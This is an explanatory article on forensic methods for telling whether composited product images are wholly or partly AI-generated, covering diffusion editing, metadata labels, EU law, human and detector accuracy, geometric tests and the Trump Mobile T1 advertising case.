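# Telling whether a composited image is wholly or partly AI-generated: what visual forensics can and cannot decide

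## Three ways to make a product picture, and what "partly AI-generated" means

Image forensics is the study of how a picture was made, using the image file, any records attached to it and other pictures for comparison. For most of its history, the field dealt with photographs that people had altered, for instance by copying an object from one photo into another or by painting a figure out. Image models are programs that produce pictures from a written description or from other pictures. Because of them, a picture can now contain no camera pixels, or a mix of camera pixels and generated ones. Investigators therefore look for generator traces, which are measurable patterns that an image model, or one of its components, leaves in the pixels.

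A seller who wants a picture of her bottle on a marble counter can make it in three ways. She can have a model generate everything from a written description. She can give a model a photograph of the real bottle and have it redraw the bottle in a new scene. Or she can build a manual composite, a picture that a person assembles from separate image parts, any of which may come from a camera or a model. Five versions of the picture cover these methods and their more confusing variants. The bottle fills 20% of the frame in each version.

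- Version A: a model generates the whole picture from text.
- Version B: the seller supplies a photo of the real bottle and an instruction, and the model outputs a new picture, bottle and counter alike. This is a reference-based edit.
- Version C: the seller cuts the bottle out of a photograph and pastes it by hand onto a counter that a model generated.
- Version D: she pastes the same cut-out onto a photograph of a real counter.
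- Version E: she runs version D through an AI enhancer, a program that sharpens or enlarges a picture by having a model redraw it.

On a phone screen the five may look much the same. In a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel picture, the bottle takes up 200,000 pixels and the counter 800,000. A model therefore output 80% of version C, but the bottle, the product for sale, is entirely photographed. In version B a model output everything, including the bottle. "Partly AI-generated" fits C in the sense that some pixels came from a model and others from a camera. It fits B only if "partly" refers to the idea behind the picture, which no pixel test measures.

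### How a model makes a picture, and how it edits one

Many image models, including the open ones that forensic researchers mostly study, are latent diffusion models. The makers of commercial tools seldom publish their designs in full. A latent diffusion model consists of an encoder, a denoiser and a decoder.

The encoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, the latent code. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the open model Stable Diffusion 2 reduces 786,432 colour values to 16,384 numbers, a forty-eighth as many. Each cell of the grid corresponds roughly to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The decoder computes a full picture from the grid. The denoiser, a neural network, operates between the encoder and the decoder. To train it, engineers take the code z of a real picture, mix it with random noise n to get a·z + b·n, and adjust the network until it can estimate n from the mixture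 and a caption. They do this for many proportions of a and b, from almost clean codes to almost pure noise.

The software makes version A without a photo of the seller's bottle. It fills the grid with random noise, uses the denoiser and the text to estimate that noise, removes part of it, and repeats. When the grid is clean, the decoder turns it into pixels. In *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 271,788 edited images for testing forensic methods, most models took 10 to 50 rounds, and FLUX.1 schnell, a fast model, took 3 to 6. The FLUX.1 models also work on a latent code, but they use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network estimates the direction from noise towards a picture.

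Version B adds the encoder. In a typical design, the encoder converts the photograph of the real bottle into a code, and the denoiser uses that code and the instruction to turn noise into a new picture. The photograph influences the new picture, but none of its pixels are copied into it. The decoder redraws the label, the glass and the cap, so the small print on the label is only as accurate as the code and the denoiser keep it. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) lists the unwanted changes that regeneration often brings: altered identities, different lighting, visible grain and a drift towards a cartoon look. An altered identity turns a face into a different person's, and the same kind of change could turn the bottle into a slightly different product.

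Often the seller wants to change only one region, say the counter behind the bottle. She draws a mask, which marks the pixels in that region, and has the model fill it. This is called inpainting. Some models are trained for this and take the mask and the rest of the picture as extra inputs. With a general-purpose model, the software can repeatedly overwrite the code outside the mask with the code of the original photo, so that only the masked part develops freely. Mareen and colleagues found that this second method, used with two FLUX.1 models that had no inpainting training, gave higher-quality results on average than the FLUX.1 variant its makers had tuned for inpainting.

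A mask limits what the model is supposed to change, but the decoder still computes the whole picture from the whole grid. An autoencoder round trip (compressing an image into a model's internal code and decoding it again) slightly changes the pixels even where the code still matches the original, and some detectors pick up the statistical effects. Saving the decoder's output as it stands produces a full regeneration, an edit after which every pixel is model output, including in areas that look unchanged. Mareen and colleagues show a portrait into which a model had painted skis. The man's teeth, sunglasses and beard had also changed a little, though they were outside the mask.

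To make a spliced edit, the software then cuts the masked region out of the model's output and pastes it into the original photograph, leaving the original pixels everywhere else. In Mareen and colleagues' workflow, every spliced edit therefore starts as a full regeneration, and the same mask and prompt produce two files that look nearly alike but differ greatly in how many of their pixels are generated. If a scratch on the cap covers 1% of the frame and the seller repairs it, about 1% of the pixels in the spliced file are generated, compared with 100% in the fully regenerated file.

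The splice can be messy in practice. Adobe's Firefly, which Mareen and colleagues used through Photoshop in early 2024, adds a soft gradient along the border, so a thin band of pixels mixes the two sources. Stable Diffusion XL shifted the colours of the entire picture so visibly that the researchers did not make spliced versions with it.

You can't always tell from a tool's name which kind of edit it produces. Pandolfini and colleagues class Firefly among the methods that regenerate the full image, whereas Mareen and colleagues got only spliced edits from it. Pandolfini and colleagues also report that full regeneration is often the default for chat-based tools, where a user types "put this on marble" and draws no mask. Version B is therefore probably the most common kind of AI product edit, though nobody in this literature seems to have counted how often each kind occurs.

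Mareen and colleagues, by contrast, compare twelve datasets of AI-edited images and find that nine contain only spliced edits. Just three distinguish spliced edits from fully regenerated ones: their own, its forerunner *TGIF* (2024), and SAGI. A good score for detecting "inpainting" on one of the other nine applies to pictures that keep their original pixels around the edit, and it may not carry over to version B.

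These steps complicate two of the five versions. The seller can get the same split as in version C, 20% camera pixels and 80% generated ones, by masking the counter, letting a model fill it and splicing the result around the untouched bottle. The division of pixels can't distinguish the two methods, but with masking, the model has the bottle as input while it fills in the counter, so it can add a fitting shadow and reflection. Version E's content is entirely photographic, but if the enhancer is generative, it regenerates the whole manual composite, and every pixel of the bottle and the counter comes from a model.

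### Three questions inside "is it AI?"

People who ask whether a picture is AI may want to know whether a model output the pixels, whether the object shown exists, or whether the picture misrepresents that object. These questions can easily have different answers for the same picture.

Version B consists wholly of generated pixels, but the bottle it shows is real. If the model kept the label, the proportions and the colour of the glass, a buyer who receives the bottle has nothing to complain about. Version D contains no generated pixels, but it may still deceive. The seller can paste the bottle in at one and a half times its true size relative to the counter, so that a small bottle looks large, or paste in a competitor's better bottle. Even an honest version D shows the bottle on a counter where it never stood. A perfect test for generator traces would correctly flag B and pass D, but a buyer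 who used those results to judge the seller's honesty could be wrong in both cases.

The answer to the second question is less clear for Version A than it looks. The picture isn't based on any particular bottle, but the bottle the model generated may closely resemble one that some company sells.

European law draws a similar distinction but partly removes it. The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing persons, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, the European Commission (2026) explains that authenticity concerns whether content is what it purports to be in its source or making, and truthfulness concerns whether what it represents is correct. An object counts as "existing" if it could plausibly exist, so the invented bottle of version A can be a deepfake.

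Under the guidelines, an AI-generated product image is a deepfake if it makes the product look better than it is in real life. A real car in front of an AI-generated background is not a deepfake, as long as the advertisement is unlikely to mislead people about the car. By that reasoning, an honest version C needs no deepfake label, and version B needs one only if the re-rendered bottle could mislead people. Version D is not a deepfake, even if it is dishonest, because it was made without AI. However, the Commission notes that the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices also prohibits misleading actions about a product's main characteristics. This prohibition covers version D because it applies whatever tool was used.

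Companies that provide image models have a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on their output. The European Commission counts content that mixes generated and human-made material as synthetic, but it exempts standard editing, such as noise reduction and sharpening for clarity. Version E may qualify for this exemption, depending on how much the enhancer changes. A picture can therefore lawfully carry no mark even if a model produced every pixel. Providers also do not have to keep a full history of the content, so a mark that shows AI involvement does not necessarily distinguish version A from version B. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market.

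Which answer is useful depends on who is asking. A buyer mostly cares whether the picture misrepresents the product. An insurer looking at a photograph of a smashed crate of bottles needs to know whether the crate and the damage exist, and generated pixels are at most a reason to ask for more evidence. Marketplaces often have rules about how images are made. Google's *AI-generated content* policy for merchants requires a metadata tag on every product image that a seller created with generative AI, even if the image shows the product accurately.

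Reporters work to a stricter standard than advertisers. The Commission treats a new background in an advertisement as minor when it is chosen for clearly aesthetic reasons, but warns that substantial AI editing of the background in a news picture may damage its authenticity. Mistakes are most serious in court. Thomson, McKeown and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dataset Diversity for GenAI Image Inpainting Localisation in Digital Forensics*, warn that undetected tampering could lead to a wrongful conviction or the release of a guilty suspect, and that a false alarm on an authentic image can also compromise a case.

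### The IPTC vocabulary

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news industry standards body, maintains a standard set of terms for the first question, the *Digital Source Type* list. The terms describe how an image was made and can be stored in the file as metadata. IPTC reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta all use them for their models' output, and that OpenAI and Google include them in Content Credentials, a signed record attached to the file. The list intentionally does not cover the other two questions. When IPTC proposed the expanded version, it explained that the terms do not describe intent and that it had deliberately left out the word "deepfake".

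The labels below follow the current official wording. The match to each version of the bottle picture is an interpretation of IPTC's definitions.

| Version | Share of pixels from a model | Real bottle behind it? | Closest IPTC label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: generated from text | 100% | No | Created using Generative AI |
| B: re-rendered from a photo | 100% | Yes | Edited using Generative AI, or Created using Generative AI |
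| C: photographed bottle, generated counter | 80% | Yes | Composite including generative AI elements |
| D: photographed bottle, photographed counter | 0% | Yes | Composite of captured elements |
| E: version D after a generative enhancer | 100% | Yes | Edited using Generative AI, or Algorithmically-altered media |

Versions C and D fit neatly. IPTC's user guide illustrates the label on version C with a composite that an artist builds in Photoshop from several images, at least one of which was created or edited with generative AI.

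Version B is harder to label. "Edited using Generative AI" covers augmentation, correction or enhancement with a generative model, and its definition names inpainting. A seller who thinks of version B as a touched-up product photo would choose this label. But under the user guide, people can also record reference images as part of the prompt for an AI-generated picture. In that case, the model created version B and the photo was only an input. The vocabulary has no term for full regeneration, and "Edited using Generative AI" covers both the spliced repair with 1% generated pixels and the regenerated file with 100%.

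Two definitions overlap for version E. "Algorithmically-altered media" covers corrections that leave the main content unchanged. IPTC's example is the "denoise" feature in Google Photos, which the guide says may or may not use generative AI.

The machine-readable codes behind the labels can also mislead. The code for "Edited using Generative AI" is compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, which looks like a term for version C. IPTC added it in July 2023 as a more specific term than "synthetic composite" for inpainting and outpainting (extending a picture beyond its edges), and has since changed the label but not the code. Google's merchant policy lists three codes that sellers must preserve. This code is not among them, although the rule is plainly meant to cover pictures such as a version B with the "edited" tag. Older files may also carry retired terms such as "Created by software", which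 IPTC replaced with more specific ones in June 2022.

An investigator who can see that a picture is a composite, but cannot tell whether the counter was photographed or AI-generated, can use the IPTC term "composite of elements". It covers mixtures in which any part may or may not be generative AI, such as a collage of images of unknown origin.

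## What can be seen in the picture, and what a matching source photo proves

Investigators usually start by looking closely at the picture, because doing so is free. Some visible faults are typical of text-to-image generation, some of cutting and pasting, and some of a model that has redrawn a real product, but few point to only one method.

### Faults that suggest generation, pasting or re-rendering

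A model that generates a product image from text has no real object to copy, so the product may be impossible to build. *Don’t Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online*, published by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat in March 2025, starts with a coffee mug supposedly carved from crystal. In the advertisement, lines in the crystal break off without meeting, there is a blurry smudge in the middle, and part of the rim fades away. Buyers later posted photos of mugs that looked little like it. Another mug, on Etsy, glows red through cracks in its stone, but it has no wires and the listing doesn't mention a battery.

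Garbled lettering on a label is another of these faults, because a model can draw letter shapes without spelling anything. However, *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) lists distorted text among the cues that are becoming unreliable as generators improve.

Comparing several pictures of one product can reveal more than studying just one. Bellingcat looked at an Etsy listing for a crochet pattern of a Highland cow. The colours, horns, hooves and nostril holes changed from photo to photo, and the glints in one cow's eyes had different shapes although both eyes faced the same way. The seller eventually told customers that the images were AI-generated.

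*Geometric Inconsistency Localization in Multi-View Image Sets* (Staelens, Mareen and colleagues, 2026) automates this comparison. The researchers took 3D scans of 1,029 objects, deformed a patch on each, and rendered the original and deformed versions from 24 viewpoints. They trained a classifier to mark where two views of an object disagree. Some training pairs showed the same deformed object twice, so that the classifier would learn to look for disagreement and not just for odd shapes. It raised far fewer false alarms than earlier methods. But the researchers made the deformations with software, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the classifier finds the mistakes of real image models. Real photos can also disagree, for example when a seller photographs two slightly different handmade cows.

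Manual compositing tends to leave faults where the parts meet, such as a hard outline, a fringe of the old background, or a bottle that seems to hover because it has no shadow at its base. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) uses test images with deliberate physical faults that make a useful checklist, which includes floating objects, missing or misdirected shadows, missing reflections, and highlights in the wrong place for the lighting. Pasting a bottle onto a counter can cause all of these, but an AI model can produce the same faults. A leftover logo from another company is better evidence because it suggests a particular source picture.

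Cut-out edges are weak evidence of deception, since catalogue photographers routinely cut out products to place them on a white background. They don't rule out AI either, since spliced edits and version C also have these edges.

A reference-based edit may look flawless until someone compares it with the real product. The model redraws the label, so "250 ml" may become "260 ml", or the cap may come out slightly taller. This clue follows from how the decoder works, but there seems to be no published count of how often current models alter a label or a product's proportions. Before relying on a mismatch, an investigator has to rule out an older label, packaging for another country, a counterfeit, and lens distortion.

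### How well people do by eye

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements from Microsoft's online game "Real or Not". Some 12,500 people played it during one week in August 2024 and were right 62% of the time. They scored below 50% on inpainted pictures, in which Stable Diffusion XL had replaced one object and most pixels were still real. Only two pictures from diffusion models had success rates under 25%. Amazon's Titan model had made each of them from a reference image and a prompt, which resembles version B, but two pictures are too few to support a general claim.

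The three hardest pictures in the game were real photographs. Only 12.6% of answers were right for a picture of US troops in Afghanistan, which had odd light and helicopter blades that seemed frozen. On this evidence, a glossy or unnatural look is a poor reason to reject a product photo, although Bellingcat mentions a "sheen" that many AI images have.

Tan and colleagues tested 136 people on pictures of damaged electronics, defective products, clothing flaws and similar problems with goods. Overall accuracy was 64.8%. Participants caught 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, no better than guessing. They also mistook 35.8% of the real photos for AI-generated ones. Participants could not zoom in, which ruled out the close inspection that Bellingcat recommends, but many complaint and claims systems show pictures in much the same way. The fastest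 fifth of answers were 72.0% correct and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people took longer over the hard cases.

The same study tested whether four general-purpose AI models from late 2025 could tell real photos from synthetic ones. They never labelled a real photo synthetic, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image pictures. A chatbot's finding that a product photo looks real was therefore very weak evidence that it was real.

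Other studies report anything from near chance to quite good:

- In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85% on real portraits and ones from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3.
- Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54% accuracy among 165 users, but he had selected difficult Midjourney pictures.
- In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised 58% of AI images of everyday life and 40% of those showing special scenarios. Both groups accepted about 80% of the real photos.

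The choice of pictures explains much of this spread. Hullman and Groh (2025) collected judgements from 50,444 participants and found that accuracy depends on the complexity of the scene, the type of fault, the viewing time, and whether a person had selected the AI images. A seller who generates twenty pictures of a bottle will publish the best one, so studies that use a model's unselected output probably overestimate how well buyers can spot AI images.

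In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) measured separately whether people looked at a local edit and whether they recognised it. He used a model to replace an object in each picture, restored the original pixels outside the mask, and tracked the gaze of 59 people through their webcams. In one picture, a dog became either a cat or a toaster. Participants looked at the edited region in 1,381 of 1,704 trials with edited pictures. They spent more of their viewing time on larger edits, but recognition depended most on whether the new object made sense in the scene, and an implausible object roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. The sample was small and webcam tracking is imprecise, but the result suggests that people checking product photos could easily miss a changed label or a repaired scratch, because such edits are small and entirely plausible.

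Good local edits can fool experts too. *CannyEdit* (2025), which presents an editing method, showed 137 people pairs of pictures, one real and one edited with that method. General users picked the edited one 49.2% of the time, and people with AI training or experience 42.0%. The figures for competing methods were 76% to 89%. The method's developers have an interest in this result, but 153 people tested for *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) also scored only 56.2% on spliced edits.

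Training helps to some extent. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which US government intelligence analysts were better at telling real images from AI-generated ones after a 30-minute session. In the session, an expert pointed out patterns in 50 AI-generated and seven real images. Those patterns came from 2024 generators, so analysts would need to repeat the training as models change.

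### Testing shadows and parallel edges with a ruler

People are especially bad at noticing wrong shadows and reflections, but can check them by drawing lines. Hany Farid, a forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, developed several such tests with colleagues. The tests rely on how cameras project a scene. A point at position (X, Y, Z) in front of a camera with focal length f appears in the picture at (fX/Z, fY/Z), so things shrink with distance Z, but straight lines stay straight if the lens doesn't bend them.

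The shadow test uses the fact that a lamp, a point on an object and the shadow of that point all lie on one line. American Scientist's *How to Detect Faked Photos* (2017) and Farid, in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*, describe the procedure:

1. Mark a distinct point on a shadow, such as the corner of a box's shadow.
2. Mark the point on the object that cast it.
3. Draw a line through both marks and extend it, beyond the edge of the picture if necessary.
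4. Repeat this for as many clear pairs of points as possible.

If one light dominates the scene, all the lines should meet at its projection, the place where the light would appear if the picture extended that far. The projection is in the upper half of the image plane if the light is in front of the camera, and in the lower half if the light is behind it. If the light is directly above or below the camera, the lines run parallel.

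Suppose the seller pastes her bottle onto the photographed counter of version D. A cup, a box and a jar already stand there, and their lines meet 800 pixels above the frame. The bottle's line misses that point by 330 pixels. If the bottle's two marks are 100 pixels apart and the meeting point is 1,500 pixels from the shadow mark, a 3-pixel marking error at the object moves the line by about 45 pixels at the meeting point. That could easily explain a miss of 40 pixels, but it is far too little to explain 330. A cup and a bottle alone would prove nothing, because any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere.

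Parallel edges allow a similar test. The joints between floor tiles run towards a vanishing point, like railway tracks. If a soap box stands square to the tiles, its edges should run towards the same point. If someone has turned the box, its edges have a different vanishing point, but as long as it stands flat, this point must lie on the same line as the vanishing points of the tiles. With three or more hand-drawn lines, there is rarely one exact crossing. Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, therefore computes the point v that minimises

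E(v) = Σ (nᵢ · (v − pᵢ))²

where pᵢ is a point on line i and nᵢ is a vector of length one at right angles to it. Each term is the squared distance from v to one line. A small remainder may come from imprecise marking or mild lens distortion, while a large one suggests that the edges don't belong to one consistent scene.

Reflections follow the same geometry. Lines that join points on the bottle to their reflections in a polished counter should meet at one point, or run parallel if the camera is level.

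Farid tried these tests on images from DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image model, and they failed nearly all of them. In 25 generated kitchens, the floor tiles had good perspective, but the perspective of the counters didn't match. In 25 pictures of cubes in sunlight, the shadows were never consistent with a single light source. In 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur at a mirror, the reflection obviously didn't match the scene. These results are dated, but the weakness hasn't entirely gone. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that models such as Stable Diffusion still often get vanishing points wrong, and offers a correction method. *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back* (Kupferschmidt, 2026), a profile of Farid in *Science*, describes sophisticated fakes as an increasing challenge to his approach.

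A failed test shows that the parts of a picture don't fit one camera and one light, but not why. Farid and his colleagues designed the tests to catch Photoshop work, years before text-to-image models existed. One of their examples is a 2012 video in which an eagle snatches a child. The shadows of the eagle and the child don't match those in the rest of the park because the makers had added computer-generated figures to real footage. The bottle in version D can fail in the same way as the one in version A. A picture can also fail because an honest photographer painted a soft shadow under her product.

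Passing a check of light and perspective is no more informative than failing one. Conventional 3D software calculates light and perspective explicitly, so its pictures pass even if the product doesn't exist. A masked edit can pass too, if the model fits the new shadow to the bottle well enough.

Many product pictures can't be tested. A studio shot on white has no tiles or table edges, and usually no second object whose shadow could be compared. Photographers often use several large, soft lamps, so there is no single dominant light, as the test assumes, and the shadows are too blurred to have clear points. A round bottle also has no corners to mark. In these cases the investigator has no result, which doesn't mean the picture has passed.

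### Finding the source photo and subtracting it

If an investigator can find a picture the seller worked from, she can compare its pixels with those of the image instead of having to judge whether the image looks plausible.

She usually begins with a reverse image search, which finds copies and lookalikes of a picture. The manufacturer's catalogue and older listings are other obvious places to look. Bellingcat searched for an apparently stained-glass cat lamp on sale for under $23 and found several shops with the same picture. More usefully, it found a review from a customer who had received cheap plastic with airbrushed paint.

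A similar picture is much weaker evidence than an exact copy. Bellingcat searched for the profile photo of a cookbook author, "Ethan Neulife". It found exact copies only on Amazon, but it also found a strikingly similar Midjourney portrait on a stock image site. The resemblance is a reason to suspect that the profile photo is AI-generated, but it doesn't show that either picture came from the other.

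Next comes alignment. The investigator marks matching details in both pictures, such as the corners of the label, and uses them to scale, rotate and shift the candidate photo until the details coincide. The bottle and the counter may need separate alignments, because a seller who pastes a bottle can also enlarge it. Then software subtracts the pictures. For each pixel and colour channel, the difference is

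D(x, y) = |P(x, y) − S(x, y)|

where P is the suspect picture and S the aligned source. Values run from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image. Drawn as a difference map, identical areas are black and changed areas are bright.

| Difference map | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero on the bottle, large elsewhere | Someone kept the bottle's pixels and replaced the scene, by hand or with a spliced edit | The bottle in the source photo may itself be generated |
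| Near zero except in one small area | A local edit with the original pixels kept around it | Hand retouching without AI |
| Small differences everywhere | A model re-rendered the picture | Recompression, resizing, sharpening or a colour change |
| Same pose and outline, but different lettering or details | A reference-based edit | Hand retouching, or another photo of a similar product from the same position |

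*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* supports part of this reading, because its spliced edits differ from the source only inside the mask. But an investigator shouldn't expect a black region with many current tools. *ManipShield* (2025), a system for analysing manipulated images, classifies FLUX Kontext, Nano Banana and Seedream 4 as models that edit the whole picture, even when the user asks for a small change.

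Small differences across the whole picture are the hardest pattern to interpret, because nearly every website resizes and recompresses what people upload. The investigator can make a baseline by resizing and compressing the source photo in the same way, then subtracting the result from the source. If the suspect picture differs from the source by no more than that, she has no reason to assume a model was involved. If it differs more, she should look at fine detail, because compression blurs a letter on the label but doesn't turn an R into a B. Misalignment can also mislead her, since a shift of one pixel produces bright outlines around every letter, even in an exact copy.

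A close match over thousands of detailed pixels is strong evidence of copying, since two separate photographs almost never have the same noise, dust and reflections. A match between plain white backgrounds is weak evidence, because any two of them will match.

A perfect match shows that two pictures share pixels. It doesn't show which came first or whether a camera took the source, and both may derive from a third picture that nobody has found. If the seller generated version A last year and pasted its bottle into a new scene today, the subtraction will correctly identify the copied pixels, but they will still be AI-generated. Failing to find a source proves even less, because the seller may have used her own unpublished photo, and only she can provide the original or layered files.

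### The Trump Mobile T1 pictures

Trump Mobile's advertisements for its T1 phone have drawn accusations both of editing pictures of other products and of using AI-generated images. The company, which licenses the US president's name, announced the gold-coloured phone in June 2025. By August, AppleInsider had reported that the website showed what appeared to be a Revvl 7 Pro 5G, an Instagram advert an iPhone 16 Pro Max, and a post on X a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, all with gold colouring and T1 branding.

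The Samsung picture is the best documented of the three. Viewers could see the logo of Spigen, a phone case maker, under the American flag on the phone's back. Android Authority's *Trump Mobile's latest T1 phone teaser fails to hide an epic Photoshop* (2025) also pointed out the cutout for Samsung's stylus. The repair company iFixit identified the particular case for PCMag, and AppleInsider described it as identical. Spigen replied "??? bro what" on X and indicated that it would sue. Engadget's *Trump Mobile is promoting its smartphone with terribly edited photos* repeats the identification but credits AppleInsider, so it adds little independent support.

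This is good evidence that the advertiser reused a picture of a Samsung phone in a Spigen case. The recognisable details and matching product support that conclusion without a difference map. Subtracting one image from the other would have been awkward because a gold filter changes the colour values everywhere. The investigator would have had to undo the tint first or compare only outlines and texture. Manual compositing is the obvious explanation for a flag laid over a logo that is still visible. But the match can't show whether Spigen's picture was a photograph or a 3D render, or whether an AI tool helped with the gold colouring.

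The AI accusation concerns later material. Trump Mobile relaunched its website with a new design in April 2026 and posted a release video in May. AI or Not's *Trump Mobile's T1* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI detection, reports that the company's software classified both the new promotional images and the video as AI. The post gives no scores or error rates, and it doesn't say how often the software flags ordinary 3D renders, which companies commonly use to show phones.

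Independent reporting supports the claim about the video. The flag on the phone has 11 stripes in one clip and nine in another, while the real US flag has 13. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump T1 Phone Arrives Nine Months Late With Wrong US Flag*, The Verge judged that the changing count "almost certainly" resulted from AI generation. The Daily Beast relays the same judgement, with the qualification that one clip seems to show a scratched camera, so some of the footage may be real. Comic Sands reports that a note X users attached to the video also mentions inconsistent texture on the phone's back. Much of this coverage goes back to The Verge, so counting each article as a separate confirmation would exaggerate the evidence.

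According to Android Authority, the phone that eventually reached customers has a flag with 11 stripes on its casing, and looks much like the HTC U24 Pro from 2024 and nothing like the Samsung-based advert. A picture showing 11 stripes may therefore be accurate, and only the change from 11 to nine still counts against the video. Different versions of a 3D model could explain that change, but together with the shifting texture, AI generation seems more likely for at least part of the video.

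The evidence that the still images are AI-generated is much weaker. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Patriot Phone Has Three Different Stripe Counts* describes three pieces of marketing with different flags, one of which was correct until the company replaced it. Redesigns could explain the differences without any AI. The only evidence that a model generated the 2026 product images is AI or Not's verdict, and the strength of that evidence depends on what its detector responds to.

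## What detectors that score the whole image respond to

AI or Not sells a whole-image detector, a classifier that gives one score for how likely an image is to be AI-generated. According to Sightengine, a competitor, the French Ministry of Defence tested several such products and presented the results in November 2026. Sightengine came first with an AUC of 0.978, the detection company Hive reached 0.929, and AI or Not reached 0.800. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI image higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. It doesn't show which property of an image the score depends on, and the verdict on an image that is part photograph and part model output can depend on that property.

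### How engineers train a detector and what its score means

Engineers start with a large collection of pictures that they have labelled real or AI-generated. A neural network computes a number f from each picture, and the training software adjusts the network until f tends to be high for AI images and low for real ones. A fixed formula converts f into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

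The score is 0.5 when f is 0 and about 0.9 when f is 2.2. Researchers usually count images that score above 0.5 as AI-generated. Hive's detector documentation, *Image and Video Detection*, recommends a threshold of 0.9.

Sightengine defines its score as confidence that the image is AI-generated, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a model made 90% of the picture. Both companies describe the task as deciding whether an image is entirely AI-generated. By that definition, version C should score low because the bottle comes from a camera, even though a model produced 80% of the pixels. In a guide for customers, Sightengine acknowledges that a binary score can't distinguish AI-assisted content, such as a picture with a generated background, from a fully synthetic image. Its separate scores for each generator may help identify the model but don't show which part of the picture came from it.

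The score isn't a reliable probability either. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, point out that f estimates the log odds that a picture is fake in the training set:

f(x) = log [ p(x | fake) · P(fake) / ( p(x | real) · P(real) ) ]

Here p(x | fake) is how common pictures like x are among the training fakes, and P(fake) is the share of fakes in the training set. If that share was half, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the picture is fake. On a marketplace where only 5% of pictures are AI-generated, those odds fall to 9 × 5/95, or about 0.47, which is a probability of 32%.

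Unfamiliar generators cause errors in the other direction. Yang and colleagues found that detectors often give lower scores to all images from these generators, so too many fall below 0.5. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) report that one detector they tested had an average AUC of 0.935 but an accuracy of only 61.9% with the threshold at 0.5. It ranked the pictures well, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues correct such shifts by adding a constant to f, but estimating that constant takes a small sample of pictures from the new source, which someone with a single suspicious product photo doesn't have.

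Another way to choose a threshold is to use only real photos. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) scores 5,000 authentic images, sorts the scores and puts the threshold at the 4,751st lowest. About 5% of the authentic images score higher, which is the false-positive rate. This rate holds only if later photos resemble the 5,000, so a threshold based on holiday snaps may not give the same rate on heavily retouched catalogue pictures.

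What f responds to depends on the training pictures. If the real and fake ones differ in some irrelevant way, the network may separate them by that difference. *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists subject matter, picture size and file format among the common differences. Real photos are mostly JPEG files, while researchers often save generated pictures without compression. In *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, Duan (2025) deliberately trained a detector with this flaw, using compressed photos and uncompressed AI versions of them. The detector then classified only 26.6% of uncompressed real photos as real and detected only 21% of AI images after compression.

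To remove such differences, many researchers now make their fakes from the real photos. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) does this by encoding and decoding each photo with an autoencoder. The detector is trained on both the original, labelled "real", and the decoded version, labelled "fake". The two versions have the same content and size, so the main remaining difference is the trace left by the decoder. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) refined this method in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* to train a detector called DDA. Li and colleagues also degrade real photos, restore them with SRGAN, a network for enlarging pictures, and label the results fake.

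These training fakes all show only things that were in front of a camera. A detector trained on them should flag version E, the hand-made composite that was run through an AI enhancer, because its developers have in effect defined pictures like that as fake.

A detector trained on images from one decoder may miss images from another. Duan trained one on images encoded and decoded by Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder, and it caught 97.3% of that model's images but only 35.3% of those from FLUX and 16.8% of those from Stable Diffusion XL. Chen and colleagues argue that decoder traces do carry over between generators, and report good results for DDA on eight test collections. Both findings may be right, because Duan's test was small, with 1,000 pictures per generator, and he used a simpler training method.

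### Why an autoencoder changes the whole picture

A detector that flags an inpainted photo might be responding to the new object or to traces the round trip left in the rest of the image. Elif Nebioglu, Emirhan Bilgiç and Adrian Popescu set out to distinguish the two in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*.

Let x be the original photo and M the mask, with M = 1 inside the region to change and M = 0 outside. If E is the encoder, D the decoder and z′ the code after inpainting, the model's output is

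y = D(z′)

Outside the mask, z′ still roughly matches the original code, so y is close to D(E(x)), the photo after a plain round trip. That is not the same as x. Many editors therefore finish with another step, pixel by pixel:

y_restored = M · y + (1 − M) · x

The picture y is a full regeneration, and y_restored is a spliced edit.

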